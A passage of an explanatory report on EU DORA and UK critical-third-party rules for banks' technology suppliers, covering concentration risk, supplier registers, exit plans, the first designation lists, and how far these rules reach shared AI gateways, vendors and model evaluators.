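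## Financial rules for critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK require banks to know which suppliers they depend on and to plan for losing them. They don't generally require banks to duplicate their cloud providers. Chrome can require promises from two log operators because one log does much the same job as another, but a cloud provider is harder to duplicate. Since late 2025, the regulators have also begun to oversee the most important suppliers directly. Some AI services come under these rules because banks use them.

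### When every bank makes the same good choice

Suppose 20 banks compare cloud providers and all choose the most reliable one. Each choice is reasonable, but a single fault can now stop payments at all 20. When payments stop at one bank, its customers can often pay from an account elsewhere, but this is much harder when payments stop at every bank at once. A bank that moves to another provider protects itself, but the other 19 still depend on the original provider. Shelby (2026) makes the same argument about AI models in *The AI Resilience Gap*. If many firms build on the same few models, they share a dependency that none of them can see from its own position or fix with its own controls.

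Supervisors traditionally handled this risk through the banks. They could tell a bank to manage a supplier better, but they usually couldn't inspect the supplier. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected many financial firms as a sign of how much British finance depended on a few providers.

### Registers, exit plans and inspections

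The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services and mark those that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or interrupt its services. Supervisors collect the registers.

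Before a bank signs a contract for such a function, it has to assess concentration risk. According to Advisera's *Article 29*, which reproduces the rule, the bank considers whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already has several such contracts with that supplier or closely connected suppliers. It then weighs the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using more than one supplier. DORA doesn't forbid the bank from signing even if it finds a concentration risk. Each assessment covers only one bank, so all 20 banks in the example could truthfully record that other providers were available.

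The bank also needs an exit plan for each service that supports a critical function. The plan identifies an alternative and sets out how the bank would keep serving customers while it moves its data. DORA requires the bank to test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The EU Data Act's switching rights should make some of these plans cheaper to carry out.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers to find suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. They consider how badly a large failure at a supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far critical functions rely on it and how easily customers could replace it. Springlex (2024) describes a two-step test that first uses numerical measures to narrow down the very large number of suppliers. A supplier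 then has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The ESAs can't designate a company that serves only its own corporate group or a single country.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

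Refusing a recommendation carries no such penalty. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, but an order to leave a major cloud provider could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The regime's reach outside Europe may also be limited. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators could have limited control over cloud providers even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

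### Nineteen suppliers in the EU, nine in the UK

The ESAs published their first list, with 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), it includes large cloud companies, data centre and network providers, and specialised financial technology suppliers. Cloudflare, whose outage happened the day the list was published, was not on it. The ESAs are supposed to update the list every year. It still had 19 names in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, and no revised version appears to have come out by late November.

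The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", based on a 2023 law. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury did not name the first four suppliers until July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). It added five more on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

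| Kind of supplier | EU list, November 2025 | UK list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Computing staff and support | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Networks and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
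| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Five of the nine companies on the UK list are also on the EU list. The British regulators can impose binding rules on designated suppliers, whereas the EU's lead authority mostly makes recommendations. The UK regime also isn't restricted to technology companies, but it oversees only the services that matter to the financial system. At BlackRock, it covers Aladdin, a platform that investment firms use to manage their portfolios.

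Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists and sell access to AI models through their clouds, but designating a cloud company in the UK doesn't automatically bring its AI services under oversight. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

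### Twenty banks, four vendors and one gateway

Suppose 20 banks use AI to screen payments for fraud, and all class this as a critical function. Four vendors supply the service, each to five of the banks. All four vendors send their requests to AI models through the same commercial gateway. If the gateway fails, all 20 banks lose their fraud screening, though none of them has a contract with its operator.

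What the supervisor learns depends on how much the vendors disclose:

| Who names the gateway | Register of a bank that uses A | Register of a bank that uses C | Supervisor's combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vendor | Vendor A | Vendor C | Four vendors with five banks each |
| A and B only | Vendor A and the gateway | Vendor C | A gateway behind ten banks |
| All four vendors | Vendor A and the gateway | Vendor C and the gateway | A gateway behind all 20 banks |

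From the first row, the supervisor might conclude that the market is reasonably well spread. The second row could be more misleading, because it makes C and D look like safe alternatives for the ten banks known to depend on the gateway.

Even in the last row, no single bank can see the full dependence. A bank that uses A, with C as its backup, could discover from its own register that both use the gateway, but only the supervisor can see that moving to B or D wouldn't help either.

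DORA includes measures to uncover such links. The authorities can count indirect reliance through subcontractors when they decide which suppliers are critical. Registers should include subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical function, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) specifies what a bank has to assess when a supplier subcontracts a service supporting such a function. Once the ESAs have designated a supplier as critical, they can also require it to report its subcontracting.

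The gateway could still go unnoticed. A bank that first uses an AI tool to draft letters may class it as unimportant and not update the register when staff start using it for fraud cases. A vendor may decide the gateway is a minor component. Registers also identify companies by official codes, and a wrong code could make one gateway look like two.

Dependence on free software is harder to find. If each of the four vendors runs its own copy of LiteLLM instead of buying a gateway, none has a contract with a gateway supplier, so there is no subcontractor to list. All 20 registers could be complete and correct without mentioning LiteLLM, and a malicious release like the one in March 2026 could still reach all four vendors. To find this dependence, the supervisor would need a list of software components as well as a list of contracts.

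### What the first two years show

Outside suppliers cause a substantial share of major technology incidents at EU financial firms. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports that these firms recorded 3,383 such incidents in 2025, and that about 29 per cent, or roughly 980, came from failures at third parties. About a third of all the incidents crossed borders, and two-thirds of the total caused little or no disruption. These are the first such figures, so they can't show whether DORA has made failures rarer or less harmful.

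The European Central Bank's (ECB) latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The review covered much more than suppliers, though, and a thorough inspector will find some deficiency at most large organisations.

The Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) summarises the Maltese regulator's 2025 findings on how firms were applying DORA's rules on suppliers. Firms had improved their concentration assessments, but some had left out required contract terms, and a few arrangements had no formal contract. A bank without a proper contract may have no right to inspect the supplier or to get its help when leaving.

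It is much less clear whether exit plans work. There seem to be no public figures on how many banks have tested theirs, what the tests involved or how many failed. According to the Maltese findings, some firms don't run appropriate tests at least once a year on all the systems behind their critical functions. If so, those firms probably haven't all rehearsed leaving a major supplier. A realistic rehearsal would be expensive, because the bank would have to run the service on the replacement for a while. Talking through the plan in a meeting would cost much less but probably wouldn't reveal that an old database can't be moved in time.

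Little evidence also exists on whether banks have realistic substitutes, and a substitute that can take on one bank may not be able to serve many at once. Suppose each of the four AI vendors could take on two extra banks at short notice. If A fails, its five customers need new vendors, and the other three have room for six. If A and B fail together, ten banks need new vendors, and C and D have room for only four. Each bank's plan looks sound on its own, so a supervisor has to add the plans together to find the shortage.

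Some suppliers build in alternatives themselves. Form3, a payment processor, says it runs its service on several cloud providers at once. This would help if one cloud failed, but not if a bank needed to leave Form3.

AI also makes it harder to know when to leave a supplier. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps returning scores on time while their quality declines, perhaps because the bank has started lending to a new group of customers or the supplier has changed the model. Because the service never goes down, an exit plan triggered by an outage would never start. Shelby suggests monitoring output quality and deciding in advance how bad it has to get before the bank treats the service as failed.

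### Cost, size and false comfort

The British regulators received 62 responses before they finalised their rules, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from suppliers. The regulators' main reply to the objection about cost is that the regime is proportionate because it covers only a few suppliers and only their systemic services.

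The regulators are consulting on how to charge suppliers for the cost of oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027. They have asked for data on suppliers' income from systemic services, which suggests they may link the fee to income. Under a flat fee, Form3 would pay as much as Microsoft. In either case, banks may pay part of the fee through higher prices.

These rules may favour large suppliers. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to meet the contract terms that banks must demand under DORA. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a supplier that sells banks $1 billion of services, and 20 per cent for one that sells them $5 million. The smaller supplier may stop selling to banks, which would leave banks with fewer substitutes. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Officials again point to proportionality, because the heaviest terms apply only to services that support critical functions.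 That helps if banks use the flexibility, but a cautious bank may find it easier to send every supplier the same long contract.

Designation puts extra duties on suppliers that are already important, so it could reduce their advantage. But it could also attract customers who see it as a mark of quality. DORA allows suppliers to ask for designation, and a supplier would probably ask only if it expected some benefit.

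The last objection is that banks will treat designation as a guarantee and become less careful. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Financial News reports that designation in the UK is not the same as authorisation, and that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. British rules also forbid designated suppliers from implying that the regulators have endorsed them. Banks that bought highly rated mortgage securities needed less capital, but choosing a designated supplier doesn't reduce a bank's duties, so the formal incentive to rely on the official label is much weaker. A busy purchasing department may still assume that somebody has checked the supplier, despite regulators' warnings.

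### Which AI services the rules reach

Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* gives DORA's definition of ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users on an ongoing basis. A hosted AI gateway or logging service easily fits this definition, but testing by people is harder to classify. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines for suppliers of services outside the definition, which Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* describes as closing the gap that DORA left. The guidelines also cover concentration and exit strategies, but only for recurrent or ongoing arrangements.

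| AI service | Do the EU's financial rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Gateway, log or online identity check that a bank buys | Yes |
| Experts a bank hires every few months to test its chatbot | Probably, under DORA or the banking guidelines |
| Experts a bank hires for a single test | Perhaps not, because the work isn't ongoing |
| Free gateway software that a bank runs itself | Only as part of the bank's own systems |
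| Gateway behind a bank's AI vendor | Yes, if it underpins a critical function |
| Evaluator that tests a model for its developer | No |

The rules affect most AI suppliers through their customers' contracts. In July 2026 the ESAs issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement put no new legal duties on AI suppliers but will affect what banks ask of them. DORA already requires banks to seek contract terms on reporting incidents, returning data, inspections, subcontracting and ending the service. For critical functions, a supplier may also have to take part in simulated attacks. A bank could use these terms to question a logging company about a leak, for example, while a small business with the same supplier might have no such right.

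EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), a summary from the EU's insurance authority, warns that attackers' AI tools could find weaknesses in shared infrastructure and exploit single points of failure across many firms. The statement is mostly about such attackers, and a shared gateway is an obvious target for them.

A laboratory's pre-release evaluator falls outside these rules for two reasons. The laboratory isn't a financial firm, so its contract with the evaluator doesn't go into any bank's register. The bank's service also doesn't depend on the evaluator to run, so GPT-6 Astra would continue to answer the bank's requests if Irregular closed.

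DORA is mainly about keeping financial services running, but a mistaken safety test could leave 20 banks with a model that is easier to trick than they believed without interrupting any of their services. A bank can ask its AI vendor who tested the model and what they found. A supervisor that collected the answers from all 20 banks could see how many relied on the same evaluator, but the standard register doesn't require this information.
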